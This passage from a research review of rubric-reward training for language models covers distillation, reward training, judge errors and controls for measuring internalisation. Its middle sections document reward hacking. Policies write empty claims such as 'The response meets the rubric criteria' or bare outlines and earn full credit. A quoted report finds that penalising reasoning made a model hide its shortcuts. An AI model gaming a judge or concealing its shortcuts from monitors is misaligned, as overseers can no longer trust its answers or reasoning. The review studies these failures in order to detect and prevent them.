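To test whether removing the teacher helps, Zheng and colleagues continued one medical run from step 200 in four ways. By steps 360 to 390, the run without a teacher had gained another 5.1 points, compared with 4.1 with a weaker teacher signal, 3.8 with an updated teacher and 2.9 with the teacher unchanged. Imitation had helped early on but was now limiting the policy's improvement. The exact timing of the removal mattered less. Removing the teacher at step 140, 171 or 200 gave final scores of 45.8, 46.8 and 46.4, compared with 44.2 when it stayed throughout. Each result comes from one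 training run.

The extra points can come from an explanation that the rubric requires but the question doesn't ask for. In one example, the question gave a calibration line for measuring lead in blood and asked for the concentration in a sample. The 4-billion-parameter models trained with GRPO, CriPO and RELAY all found the correct value, but only the RELAY model explained that the line's small offset came from background signal. That explanation raised its score to 1.00, while the others scored 0.80.

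The same experiments also show that the policy fell well short of the teacher it was trained to imitate. At step 140 of the smaller model's medical run, the teacher scored 90.5 with the rubric in view, and the policy scored 40.4 without it. By then the distillation loss had fallen by about two thirds and was levelling off, but the two models' most likely next tokens still differed at 56% of positions. RELAY's loss compares only the relative probabilities of the 64 tokens the teacher rates most likely, so it can fall while the policy still gives higher probability to tokens outside that set. The self-internalization gap should be interpreted with similar caution, since such a measure can fall sharply while most of the difference in scores remains.

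### What the reward adds

The five groups disagree about whether imitation can replace reward. The table shows one model from each group. The reward column is for GRPO with rubric scores, and the last column is for self-distillation without reward.

| Experiment | Model and test | Untrained | Reward | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, RubricHub medicine | 25.1 | 35.5 | 37.0 |
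| Bablani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HealthBench | 16.9 | 19.3 | 21.5 |
| Gu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, six tests | 65.9 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Xia and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, five tests | 64.2 | 69.1 | 60.1 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, five tests | 52.0 | 59.5 | 53.5 |

Each group's results favoured the method it was proposing, and some of the baselines look weak. GRPO barely improved the model in Bablani and colleagues' experiment, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues' run with a strong judge raised the same model's HealthBench score by about ten points. Xia and colleagues tested their self-distilled models after 400 steps, which may have been too late, since self-distillation in Zheng and colleagues' runs peaked between steps 20 and 185 and then declined. *OPD Before RL* also found that distillation from a teacher with the rubric ended below direct reward training on all three of its benchmarks.

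Reward training therefore seems to improve the policy more than imitation does when the judge is good and the run is long, probably because it scores the policy's own output and doesn't keep the policy close to a teacher. But a policy can make much of the same improvement without any reward, so better first drafts after GRPO are poor evidence on their own that the reward instilled the criteria. The training may mostly have taught the model to answer by default in the way it already does when it sees almost any rubric.

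Both routes fall far short of the untrained model with the rubric in its prompt. By the same rough calculation, GRPO recovered 16% of the lift from the rubric in medicine and 9% in science, compared with 20% and 11% for self-distillation. Combining the two helps, but RELAY's best checkpoint in the smaller model's medical run was only 14.8 points above the starting score on validation questions. Part of the remaining gap can't be closed because the rubrics contain facts that the policy doesn't know. CriPO's models could meet some criteria on request but missed them on their own, which suggests that another part is a failure to learn when to use what the model already knows.

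## Answers that satisfy the judge without the required content

A policy can earn credit for a criterion it missed if the judge makes a mistake. Mahmoud and colleagues found that most of the undeserved credit they measured went to answers with some relevant content, such as half of a compound requirement. Later experiments produced answers with almost none of the required content, including some that simply stated that they had met the criteria.

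### Claims of compliance

The clearest case is in *OPD Before RL*, which compares two ways of preparing a small model for rubric training. Both use a 32-billion-parameter teacher that can see the rubric. In the first, the small model learns to reproduce complete answers written by the teacher. The second, on-policy distillation, works like self-distillation but with a larger model as the teacher. Both of the resulting models were then trained with GRPO, using the same judge, Qwen3-32B.

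After 600 steps of GRPO on science questions from RubricHub, the researchers searched the answers for phrases that mentioned the rubric or vouched for the answer's correctness, structure or length. They then had Qwen3-32B grade the flagged answers again, this time requiring it to ignore such claims and quote supporting text for every content criterion it marked as met.

| How the policy started | Answers flagged | Original score | Score after regrading |
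|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the teacher's answers | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| On-policy distillation | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

For the first policy, the flagged answers' scores fell by about 0.57 on average. Nearly all of the drop came from the new instructions, and a further check of the quotations lowered the overall score only from 0.422 to 0.404. So the judge could detect most of the empty answers once it was instructed to check for them.

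The small drop in the second row is less informative. Because the judge regraded only the flagged answers, the second policy's average could not have fallen by more than 0.017, whatever the other answers contained. The small number of flagged answers is better evidence, although a search for set phrases can miss other shortcuts.

One task is to derive a Boltzmann distribution and its partition function under a minimum-separation constraint. The distribution gives the probability of each state of a physical system, and the partition function is the sum that makes those probabilities add up to one. The first policy's answer lists the steps of a derivation as if they had been carried out, gives its own length as at least 7,000 words, and ends with "The response meets the rubric criteria." The published excerpt contains no formula, yet the judge gave the answer full marks.

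The second policy wrote out the partition function,

$$Z=\sum_{\{n_i\}}e^{-\beta\sum_i n_i\epsilon_i},$$

restricted the sum to arrangements with enough separation, and divided by $Z$ to get the probabilities. It scored 0.648. A real derivation gives the judge specific steps to find missing or wrong, while a general claim of success can seem to cover every criterion at once. If both answers had been in the same group, GRPO would have reinforced the empty one.

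Once such claims of success are common, the rubric reward may no longer correct them. At step 600, all eight answers received full credit in 41.2% of the first policy's groups. GRPO had no differences in rubric score to learn from in those groups, so a claim of success could persist without further reinforcement.

### Why the starting point matters

GRPO can reinforce a claim of compliance only after the policy has written one. The paper suggests that the first policy learned to make these claims from its teacher, whose prompt contained the rubric and instructions to maximise the score without mentioning the rubric. The teacher's answers may still have included such claims alongside real content. The policy would then have learned to produce both, and GRPO would have favoured the claims because they were easier to write than the content and earned the same credit.

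In on-policy distillation, the policy gets the teacher's corrections on text it wrote itself and never reproduces a whole answer by the teacher, so it has less chance to pick up the teacher's remarks about the answer. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by removing such remarks from the teacher's answers.

A repeat of the first method used a teacher that had to write a complete answer and was not told to maximise the score. The new policy learned a different shortcut and wrote outlines of answers. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it wrote instructions such as "Discuss the performance implications of defragmentation on SSDs", and the judge awarded all 30 points. By step 896, a search flagged 42.6% of answers for containing at least five bullet points of this kind. Regrading the flagged answers lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.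 Some of them may have been legitimate advice, since the search flagged any list of instructions. Still, the result suggests that changing the teacher's prompt is not enough when the judge accepts a plan in place of an answer.

The paper's main comparison shows a much smaller difference between the two starting points. GPT-4o-mini graded every answer to the held-out science questions and was told to ignore unsupported claims. The 7-billion-parameter policies scored 0.815 after training to reproduce the teacher's answers and 0.829 after on-policy distillation. Either the first policy's answers came from a checkpoint where the shortcut was less common, or GPT-4o-mini failed to detect many answers that lacked the required content.

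### Removing the evidence

Searching for suspicious phrases works only if researchers know which phrases to look for. Fan and Yoon used a more general test, in which they removed the content that a criterion requires and checked whether the judge still gave credit. They call credit for entirely missing content "vacuous credit".

In one example, a patient with a stent asks how often to have check-ups and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The policy's response only mentions that guidelines differ between regions and gives no schedule, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

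To measure how common this is, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had received credit during training. GPT-5.5 made two edited versions of each, one without the content that a particular criterion required and the other without some generic statements irrelevant to that criterion. The table shows how often the judge still gave credit.

| Training judge | Required content removed | Generic statements removed |
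|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

The second column is a control, because any edit can change a verdict. Compared with the control, removing the required content lowered credit by only 11 percentage points with GPT-4o-mini and 25 with GPT-5.4-mini. Some of the original answers may already have lacked the required content, leaving nothing to remove. The figures are therefore evidence that credit often doesn't depend on the content, but they don't precisely measure how often the judge overlooks a deletion.

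Wrongly awarding points for one rubric item can reverse an answer's effect on training. Suppose the stent rubric gives 5 points for asking where the patient lives, 4 for a typical schedule and 3 for listing symptoms that need urgent care. The answers and points below are invented.

| Answer | Points from the judge | Advantage | Points deserved | Correct advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for location, lists symptoms | 8 | +0.73 | 8 | +1.21 |
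| Says guidelines vary, lists symptoms | 8 | +0.73 | 3 | −0.99 |
| Gives a schedule, lists symptoms | 7 | +0.24 | 7 | +0.77 |
| Lists symptoms only | 3 | −1.70 | 3 | −0.99 |

GRPO should make the second answer less likely, but the mistaken 5 points make it more likely. They also raise the group's average, which weakens the reinforcement of the two better answers. When Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with each of the two judges, the training reward rose while scores from a panel of three stronger judges fell.

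### Requiring evidence for credit

Fan and Yoon's remedy, MetaRubric, has the judge give three scores for each criterion instead of one. Satisfaction measures whether the answer meets the requirement, coverage whether the required information or action is present, and support whether the answer and the permitted sources back it up. The criterion earns the lowest of the three:

$$\rho_k=\min\big(u_k^{\text{sat}},\,u_k^{\text{cov}},\,u_k^{\text{sup}}\big)$$

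The answer about regional guidelines should get zero for coverage because it never asks for the patient's location, and a high satisfaction score can't make up for that. But the same judge assigns all three scores, so the method works only if the judge notices an omission when asked about it directly. The regrading in *OPD Before RL* suggests that a judge can often do this.

A second part of the reward doesn't depend on the judge. A small model answers multiple-choice questions about the case using only the policy's answer, so a claim to have covered everything would not help it choose the right option. MetaRubric also pairs each prompt with a copy that has one relevant fact changed, such as the patient's age, to show which requirements depend on that fact.

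Between stages of training, the method gives more weight to the types of criteria that the policy often fails. It also rewrites vague criteria, so "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". It keeps a revision only if the judge then agrees more closely with a reference panel and a separate review finds that the meaning hasn't changed.

On PubMedQA, a set of yes, no or maybe questions about medical research, MetaRubric raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 52.6% to 78.4%. Ordinary GRPO reached 72.4%, and Dr. GRPO, which changes the update rather than the rubric, reached 76.6%. Dr. GRPO also scored 13.3 on HealthBench-Hard, against 13.0 for MetaRubric. Comparing MetaRubric only with ordinary GRPO therefore exaggerates how much the evidence checks achieved.

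Removing only those checks lowered the HealthBench-Hard score by 1.2 points and the score on questions about dental X-rays by 2.6. These are modest effects from single training runs. Fan and Yoon did not repeat the deletion test with the new scoring, so they did not directly test whether the new scoring stops answers from getting credit for missing content.

### Which criteria improve first

Some criteria are much easier to meet than others, even with an accurate judge. In *Autorubric*'s small training run, style, phrasing and format improved most while some factual criteria stayed unmet, even though answers at the best checkpoint were 33% shorter (733 tokens instead of 1,097).

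These may not be cases of surface compliance, since an answer that uses the format a criterion asks for has met that criterion. The order of improvement is also uncertain, because the researchers sorted the criteria by keyword and looked at the answers to only four prompts at each checkpoint.

The best checkpoint's gain was smaller with a second judge. Gemini 3 Flash, which had supplied the reward, scored the model 0.756 before training and 0.795 after. GPT-5.4-mini graded newly generated answers and scored them 0.772 and 0.795, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It counted 25 perfect answers out of 81 before training and 26 after, while Gemini 3 Flash had counted 21 and 30. Part of the original gain may therefore be specific to how Gemini 3 Flash grades, but the two judges also graded different answers.

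In the fifth and final pass through the training prompts, the answers grew longer again, to an average of 1,452 tokens. The score on the test prompts fell to 0.629 by step 45, well below its starting value. A developer who checked only for growing length would have seen no problem at step 25 and a clear one by the end, but would not have known at either point which criteria were still unmet.

### Hiding criteria at random

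General requirements such as "well-organized" appear in many rubrics, so a template that satisfies them can earn credit on prompt after prompt. In Yang and colleagues' runs with the ordinary reward, answers from late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late science answer reached the length limit.

Their method, Rubric Dropout, leaves a random fraction $f$ of the criteria out of the reward at each training step. If $m_k=1$ for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that drops out, the reward becomes

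$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_k m_k\,w_k\,s_k}{\sum_k m_k\,w_k}$$

where $s_k$ is the judge's verdict. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, because GRPO's comparison would be meaningless if some answers faced an easier list. At least three criteria always remain, and evaluation uses the full rubric.

Dropout makes the reward for exploiting one criterion less steady than the reward for meeting several, but does not reduce its relative average. Suppose an answer leads its group by 6 points and each criterion has a 50% chance of dropping out. If the whole lead comes from one criterion, it will be either 6 or 0, with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 3. If it comes from six criteria worth 1 point each, the average is still 3 but the standard deviation is only about 1.2. The model should therefore learn more slowly from an advantage on one criterion than from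 a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

By the same reasoning, dropout would probably do little against a general claim of compliance. If the judge accepts "The response meets the rubric criteria" as evidence that every criterion is met, the claim earns credit whichever criteria remain, just as a good answer would.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on medical and science questions from benchmarks not used in training. The table shows how many more points the answers received from the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, than from the reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged over steps 400 to 600.

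| Subject and model size | No dropout | About 30% | About 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, 8 billion | 37.2 | 29.9 | 29.5 |
| Science, 4 billion | 46.6 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 48.1 | 45.2 | 43.9 |
| Medicine, 8 billion | 40.3 | 38.7 | 38.4 |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 46.9 | 43.2 | 44.4 |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 50.0 | 50.7 | 52.5 |

The difference narrowed in every case except the smallest medical model, where it grew. For the largest model with 50% dropout, it narrowed because the reference judge's score rose by 7.0 points in science and 2.0 in medicine, while the training judge's score hardly changed. The science gains were largest on criteria requiring comparisons, limitations or impact, and smaller on those requiring examples.

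Dropout slowed the decline in quality but did not stop it. The largest model's reference score in science fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. Even at that rate, the two judges' scores were almost 30 points apart.

Most of these results come from single training runs, and scores varied substantially between runs in the one setting that was repeated. With 50% dropout, the 4-billion-parameter medical model had a reference score of 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in another. Its score without dropout was 23.2, so the reported 3.0-point gain disappeared in the second run. Variation between runs is less likely to explain the 7-point gain in science than the smaller gains in medicine.

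Random dropout also often fails to remove every version of a repeated criterion. If three criteria state the same requirement in different words, a 50% dropout rate removes all three only 12.5% of the time, so the policy can usually still earn credit for the same shortcut. A variant called Block Dropout, which groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, raised the reference score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. However, the largest gain comes from the medical setting, which was run twice, and it falls to about 0.9 when both runs of each method are averaged.

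### When training penalises the words

Developers might try to stop claims of compliance by penalising the phrases that give them away. Google's analysis of a small training run, not part of any production model, suggests how this could go wrong. The analysis concerns a single penalty on the model's written reasoning rather than a rubric.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), compares the start and end of that run. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61%. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty was assigned without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which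 suggests that the penalty caused the change.

Rubric training could fail in a similar way. If the reward penalised phrases such as "meets the rubric criteria", a policy might drop the phrases but keep writing empty answers, which a search for those phrases would then miss. It is safer to require the judge to quote the derivation, the schedule or the question about location, because credit then depends on the content the criterion asks for.

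## How to test for internalisation against an untrained model

A trained model's first drafts can score higher than an untrained model's because the trained model has learned the criteria, because it writes more, because the judge makes mistakes, or because the researchers prompted the untrained model badly. These explanations predict different results, so the right comparison can tell them apart. An October 2026 experiment on chest X-rays included an unusually large number of such comparisons. Its method is a good example to follow, although it doesn't test internalisation as such, because the policy fills in a checklist instead of being graded on one.

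### Checklists for chest radiographs

In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking*, Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads images and text. The model being trained, called the policy, filled in a checklist of 12 findings, such as fluid around the lungs, from a chest X-ray. A frozen copy of the same model was the training judge. It read the checklist and one sentence from a radiology report, without the image, and decided whether the checklist supported the sentence. The policy never saw the sentence. It received a reward of 1 if the judge's verdict matched a label extracted automatically from the report, and 0 otherwise.

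For testing, the researchers paired X-rays whose labels agree on 11 findings and differ on the one that the sentence describes. The judge should therefore accept the sentence for one image and reject it for the other. The score is

$$Y=\text{share of pairs right on both images}-\text{share of pairs wrong on both images}$$

If the policy writes the same checklist for every image, the judge gets exactly one verdict right in each pair, so $Y$ is zero even if the checklist is plausible.

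The researchers trained the policy three times with different random seeds. They compared the results with the untrained model's on 273 pairs from patients not in the training data.

| What read the checklists | Untrained score | Average gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check | 3.3 | 12.6 | 6.9 to 18.2 |
| MedGemma, a medical model from another family | 2.2 | 11.8 | 5.2 to 18.6 |
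| Training judge | 4.0 | 6.6 | 2.3 to 11.0 |

The rule-based check only compares the checklist's mark for a finding with the sentence, so a lenient language model can't inflate the result. The training judge measured the smallest gain, whereas in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments the weak training judge measured a much larger gain than the reference judges did.

Before reading any of these checklists, the researchers wrote down their criteria for success. Both the rule-based check and MedGemma had to show a gain of at least five points. The researchers also had to be able to rule out a rise of more than five points in false alarms (rejections of sentences that match the label). The gains were large enough, but MedGemma's false alarms could have risen by as much as 8.8 points, so the researchers reported a trade-off instead of a success. No radiologist checked the labels, so the scores measure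 agreement with the written reports, not clinical accuracy.

### The same checklists in two formats

The policy often left findings out. The three trained models listed averages of 7.6, 10.7 and 11.9 of the 12 findings, compared with 10.4 before training. During training, a program had put the findings in a fixed order and marked every missing one as absent before the judge read the list. The main evaluation instead used the checklists as the policy wrote them. Vosoughi and colleagues then had both judges read the same saved checklists in each format, for 237 pairs already used for development.

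| Judge | Gain, as written | Gain, training format |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| MedGemma | 7.0 | 3.1 |

The two gains moved in opposite directions, although the policy and its checklists had not changed. Neither movement is clear by itself, but they differed by 6.2 points, with an interval of 2.0 to 10.5. On new patients, they differed by 7.7 points. With one judge and one format, the researchers could have reported a gain anywhere from 3.1 to 7.0 points, depending on which they chose.

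The judges differed in how they treated findings that the checklist didn't mention. Gemma-3-4B accepted 1% of sentences that correctly denied such a finding, while Phi-4-mini accepted 97%. Penalising the policy for leaving findings out made it list all 12 on every image, but produced no detectable improvement in $Y$. A rubric judge also has to decide how to treat what an answer leaves out. Researchers can save their model's answers and score them again under a second grading prompt. Rescoring took minutes on one graphics processor in the X-ray experiment.

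### Shuffling, supervision and a second model

Vosoughi and colleagues also shuffled the checklists 200 times among images with the same finding and type of sentence. The untrained model's unshuffled score of 2.9 was within the range of its shuffled scores. The three trained models' unshuffled scores were 13.9, 12.2 and 7.6, above their highest shuffled scores of 8.8, 8.0 and 6.7. The trained models' checklists therefore contained information about the particular image.

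Researchers could run a similar test on rubric training by scoring each answer against the rubric for a different question in the same field. Headings, disclaimers and claims of compliance would still earn credit, while content specific to the question mostly would not. If most of the gain remained under the swapped rubrics, the policy would have learned general habits. Some of those habits could be worth having, but the test would not show whether they are.

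To check whether reinforcement learning was a good way to teach this task, the researchers also compared it with training the model directly on the labels. Direct training raised the rule-based score by 15.1 points, while a reinforcement learning run on the same development pairs raised it by 9.7. Each figure comes from one run, and the researchers settled on the successful supervised version only after an earlier one had marked no items as present on 432 of 476 checklists. They claim only that verdicts on single sentences carry enough information for the policy to learn something about the labels.

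The same recipe produced no detectable gain with a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the positive result has been shown in only one model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score rose by 2.1 points, with an interval of −3.3 to 7.7, and it ended up listing a single finding for each image.

### Ten controls for rubric training

| Possible explanation for better first drafts | Control |
|---|---|
| The researchers tested the untrained model under worse conditions | Untrained model, identical prompt and scoring |
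| The model only needed to know the criteria | Untrained model with the rubric in its prompt |
| Training made good answers more frequent without adding new ones | Untrained model with several attempts or a revision |
| Longer answers meet more criteria | Answers of matched length |
| Any similar training would have helped | Training on random rewards or mismatched rubrics |
| The policy learned the listed items but not the quality behind them | Criteria held out of training |
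| The policy learned one type of task | Unfamiliar tasks |
| The policy exploits the judge's mistakes | An unrelated judge |
| The rubric omits something important | Judging without the rubric |
| The training run was lucky | Several seeds |

Giving the trained and untrained models the same prompt is necessary but may not be enough for a fair comparison. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that putting mathematics questions into the official chat format sharply lowered the scores of two Qwen models that had no instruction training. Reinforcement learning in that format could recover the lost points and so appear to teach mathematics. Chandak and colleagues argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model when that model is given a few worked examples or asked to reason step by step, since neither requires any training.

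In the X-ray experiment, the trained policy failed a test of this kind. When the untrained model read the report sentence first, then looked at the image and reasoned step by step, it scored 16.1 on the new patients, with false alarms on 18.6% of the matching sentences. The trained checklists scored 10.6 under the training judge, with false alarms on 55.9%.

An evaluator can show the untrained model the rubric to test whether it can already meet the criteria, as Mahmoud and colleagues' model mostly could. This comparison is also useful in practice when the checklist is fixed, because a developer could put the list in every prompt and skip the training.

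Sampling several attempts at each task shows whether training has extended what the model can do. In an early run of the X-ray experiment, the policy's success rate on a single attempt rose from 44% to 47%, but the share of images with at least one success in eight attempts stayed at 59%. The policy had become slightly more reliable on images it could already handle, which is evidence against a new skill but not against internalisation. A revision step, like the one in *EvoIdeator*, serves the same purpose.

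### Matching length

Rubric training can lengthen one model's answers far more than another's. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), ordinary GRPO increased the typical answer length by 134% for Qwen3.5-2B and by 18% for Llama-3.1-8B. A tester can match length by asking the untrained model for answers as long as the trained model's, which gives it the same room to meet criteria. If the untrained model then scores the same, the trained model may have learned little more than to write longer answers.

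Researchers can also adjust the scores statistically for length and style, and this can change which of two methods ranks higher. *RubricArmor* (2026) compares policies trained on rubrics from different generators. With Qwen2.5-7B, ChasingTail won more raw comparisons than RubricArmor but fell behind after these adjustments. Such adjustments can overcorrect, because some questions need a longer answer. Reporting both the raw and adjusted scores avoids having to decide in advance how much of the extra length was useful.

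### Training on random rewards

A reward can improve a model without containing any information about quality. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to a limit in GRPO, which typically stops pushing a token once its probability has changed by 20% in a round of updates. Without this limit, random pushes would be expected to cancel out. A token with a probability of 0.90 can rise to 1 without reaching its upper limit of 1.08, but downward pushes stop at 0.72. A token with a probability of 0.05 can rise only to 0.06 before the pushing stops. The limit therefore favours whatever the model already tends to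 write. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in Python-like code that it never runs, and its answers are more often correct when it does so. The share of answers containing such code rose from 65% to over 90% during training.

Later work disputes that account. *Reasoning or Memorization?* repeated the experiment and suggests that the model may have seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60%, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a clean test, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the effect to stored answers. The review gives a third explanation, that stronger models benefit more, because the limit's effect seems too small to explain the gains and some models outside the Qwen family also improve. It leaves the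 question open.

The effect also depends on the task and the prompt. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on only two kinds of logic puzzle. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a partly trained OLMo-2 model received random rewards on strings of random tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether a mathematics instruction accompanied the strings. An instruction can evidently bring out useful behaviour, which random updates then sometimes reinforce.

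All this evidence comes from tasks with a right answer. It still matters for rubric training because most of the policies in the rubric experiments are Qwen models, the family with the clearest gains from random rewards. But most of these policies had already been instruction-trained, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* found only marginal gains for the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards could therefore have only a small effect on rubric scores, but nobody seems to have measured it.

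The lay summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends runs with spurious rewards as a standard control. In rubric training, researchers could shuffle the judge's scores among the 16 answers to each prompt. GRPO would then receive the same set of rewards, but they would no longer match the answers that earned them. Any first-draft gain that remained could not have come from the criteria.

### Training on the wrong rubric

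A mismatched rubric removes only the information specific to the question, whereas random rewards remove all the information in the rubric. One could train a policy on medical questions and score each answer with the rubric for another medical question. If the policy improved as much as it does with the right rubrics, it would have learned what medical rubrics have in common. Gu and colleagues found almost this result with self-distillation. No comparable experiment with GRPO seems to exist.

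The closest evidence comes from *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench conversations with one fixed rubric instead of the rubrics written for each conversation. The HealthBench score rose by 14.6%, which was competitive with training on the individual rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues had found that a fixed list did worse. The newer method also makes other changes to training, including a curriculum and comparisons between pairs of answers, so its success doesn't show that individual criteria are unnecessary.

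A less drastic control would damage the rubrics in known ways. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) includes prompts for this, including one for replacing exact requirements with vague words such as "clear" or "appropriate" while keeping the topic the same. Training one policy on the original rubrics and another on the damaged ones could show whether the precise wording of a criterion affects what a policy learns.

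### New criteria, tasks, judges and seeds

Researchers can also leave some criteria out of training and use them only for the final test. For example, *Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation* (2026), a paper on job search, scored search queries with a separate evaluation rubric and a judge from another model family. The model scored 0.60 before GRPO. Training on an early rubric, which did not penalise copying text from a user's profile, lowered the score to −0.65. With a fuller rubric, it ended at 0.56.

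When researchers split one rubric into training and held-out criteria, they should hold out whole groups of related criteria. Otherwise, success on a held-out criterion may follow directly from a training one. For example, a model trained to warn about dizziness may also advise standing up slowly. Unfamiliar tasks, especially exams with an answer key, are a stricter test.

A larger judge is not necessarily independent of the training judge. Vosoughi and colleagues reread their checklists with a model from the training judge's family that had about four times as many parameters. The change of format had almost the same effect on the gain measured by each judge, with differences of 0.1 and 0.7 points. The effect was different for MedGemma, which comes from another family. Even an unrelated judge can reward a poor answer if the rubric is incomplete, so judging without the rubric is a separate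 control.

The X-ray results also show why several seeds are needed. On new patients, the gains measured by the training judge were 1.8, 6.6 and 11.4 points across three runs, so a single run could have been misleading. The gains on the rule-based check varied less, at 13.6, 11.0 and 13.2 points. The variation between runs in one setting is a poor guide to the variation in another. When Rezaei and colleagues trained one of their self-distilled models three times, its best scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.4 points.

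### Four scores from two models

The basic test needs four scores, from the untrained and trained models, each with and without the rubric. The table below uses invented numbers to show three possible outcomes for the trained model, as percentages of the available points.

| Model | Prompt only | Rubric in prompt | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30 | 75 | 45 |
| Trained, outcome A | 42 | 77 | 35 |
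| Trained, outcome B | 42 | 60 | 18 |
| Trained, outcome C | 30 | 48 | 18 |

Write $U$ for the untrained model's scores and $T$ for the trained model's. In outcome A, the first-draft gain is $42-30=12$ points, and the fraction of the lift that training recovered is

$$\frac{T_{\text{prompt}}-U_{\text{prompt}}}{U_{\text{rubric}}-U_{\text{prompt}}}=\frac{12}{45}\approx 27\%$$

The trained model still follows a rubric as well as before, so this outcome fits partial internalisation.

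Outcome B has the same first-draft gain, but the trained model now does much worse with the rubric in its prompt. The lift has shrunk by 27 points, or 60%, which could look like impressive progress. The shrinkage has two parts:

$$\underbrace{(45-18)}_{\text{fall in lift}}=\underbrace{(42-30)}_{\text{better first drafts}}+\underbrace{(75-60)}_{\text{worse use of the rubric}}$$

Only 12 of the 27 points come from better first drafts. In outcome C, the lift shrinks by the same amount even though first drafts haven't improved. The self-internalization gap can shrink for the same reason. The target in the recovered fraction should also come from the untrained model. With the trained model's score of 60 as the target, outcome B would appear to have recovered $12/30$, or 40%.

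To find out where the 12 points came from, researchers could train two more models and compare their prompt-only scores. These figures are also invented.

| Training | Prompt-only score | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | |
| Rubric scores shuffled among the answers | 32 | 2 |
| Rubrics for other questions in the field | 37 | 5 |
| The right rubrics | 42 | 5 |

Here, 2 points come from training that contains no information about quality, 5 from what the field's rubrics have in common, and only the last 5 from matching the criteria to the question. If the middle two models also wrote longer answers, the researchers would have to compare answers of similar length before crediting the rubrics with the 5 points they seem to have added.

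### Ten points on 96 prompts

Suppose the untrained model meets a criterion on 38 of 96 prompts and the trained model on 48. The scores are 39.6% and 50.0%, a difference of 10.4 points. If the two models had answered separate samples of 96 prompts, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.396\times0.604}{96}+\frac{0.5\times0.5}{96}}\approx 0.071$$

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or 14 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from −4 to 24 points. Halving the margin would take four times as many prompts.

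But both models normally answer the same prompts, and some prompts are easier than others. A comparison prompt by prompt removes that source of variation. Let $b$ be the number of prompts where only the trained model meets the criterion, and $c$ the number where only the untrained model does. With $n$ prompts, the difference is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

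| Only the trained model meets it | Only the untrained model meets it | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 10.4 points | 2 to 19 |
| 30 | 20 | 10.4 points | −4 to 25 |

Both rows have the same totals, 38 and 48, but only the first gives good evidence of an improvement. In the second, the models disagree on more than half of the prompts, so the difference of 10 could easily be chance.

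*EvoIdeator* gives each model's scores with separate intervals, so readers can't make the prompt-by-prompt comparison that might settle whether an item such as Innovation improved.

With a longer rubric, the uncertainty should come from resampling whole prompts, because a single bad answer can fail many criteria at once. Ninety-six prompts with 20 criteria each give 1,920 verdicts, but these shouldn't be counted as separate observations. Vosoughi and colleagues went further and grouped pairs that shared a patient, which left 245 independent groups for 273 pairs. Their intervals still describe only variation between patients for the three models they trained, and don't cover what a fourth training run might produce.

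### Which controls the experiments used

All the experiments in the table include scores for the untrained model, but many ran each setting only once. The X-ray experiment and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated their main comparisons three times. Rezaei and colleagues did so for one model and subject, and Yang and colleagues ran one setting twice. None of the experiments is known to have included training on random rewards or on rubrics swapped between prompts.

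| Experiment | Other comparisons | Scoring apart from the training judge | Test that needs no rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EvoIdeator* | Untrained model revising with and without comments | Newer judge from the same developer | None |
| Bhattarai and colleagues | Training on example answers | Answer keys | Mathematics and science exams |
| Gunjal and colleagues | Judge without a rubric; fixed list of criteria | Answer key | Science exam |
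| *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* | Judge without a checklist; reward models; scores adjusted for length or style | Programs that check instructions | Instructions with checkable constraints |
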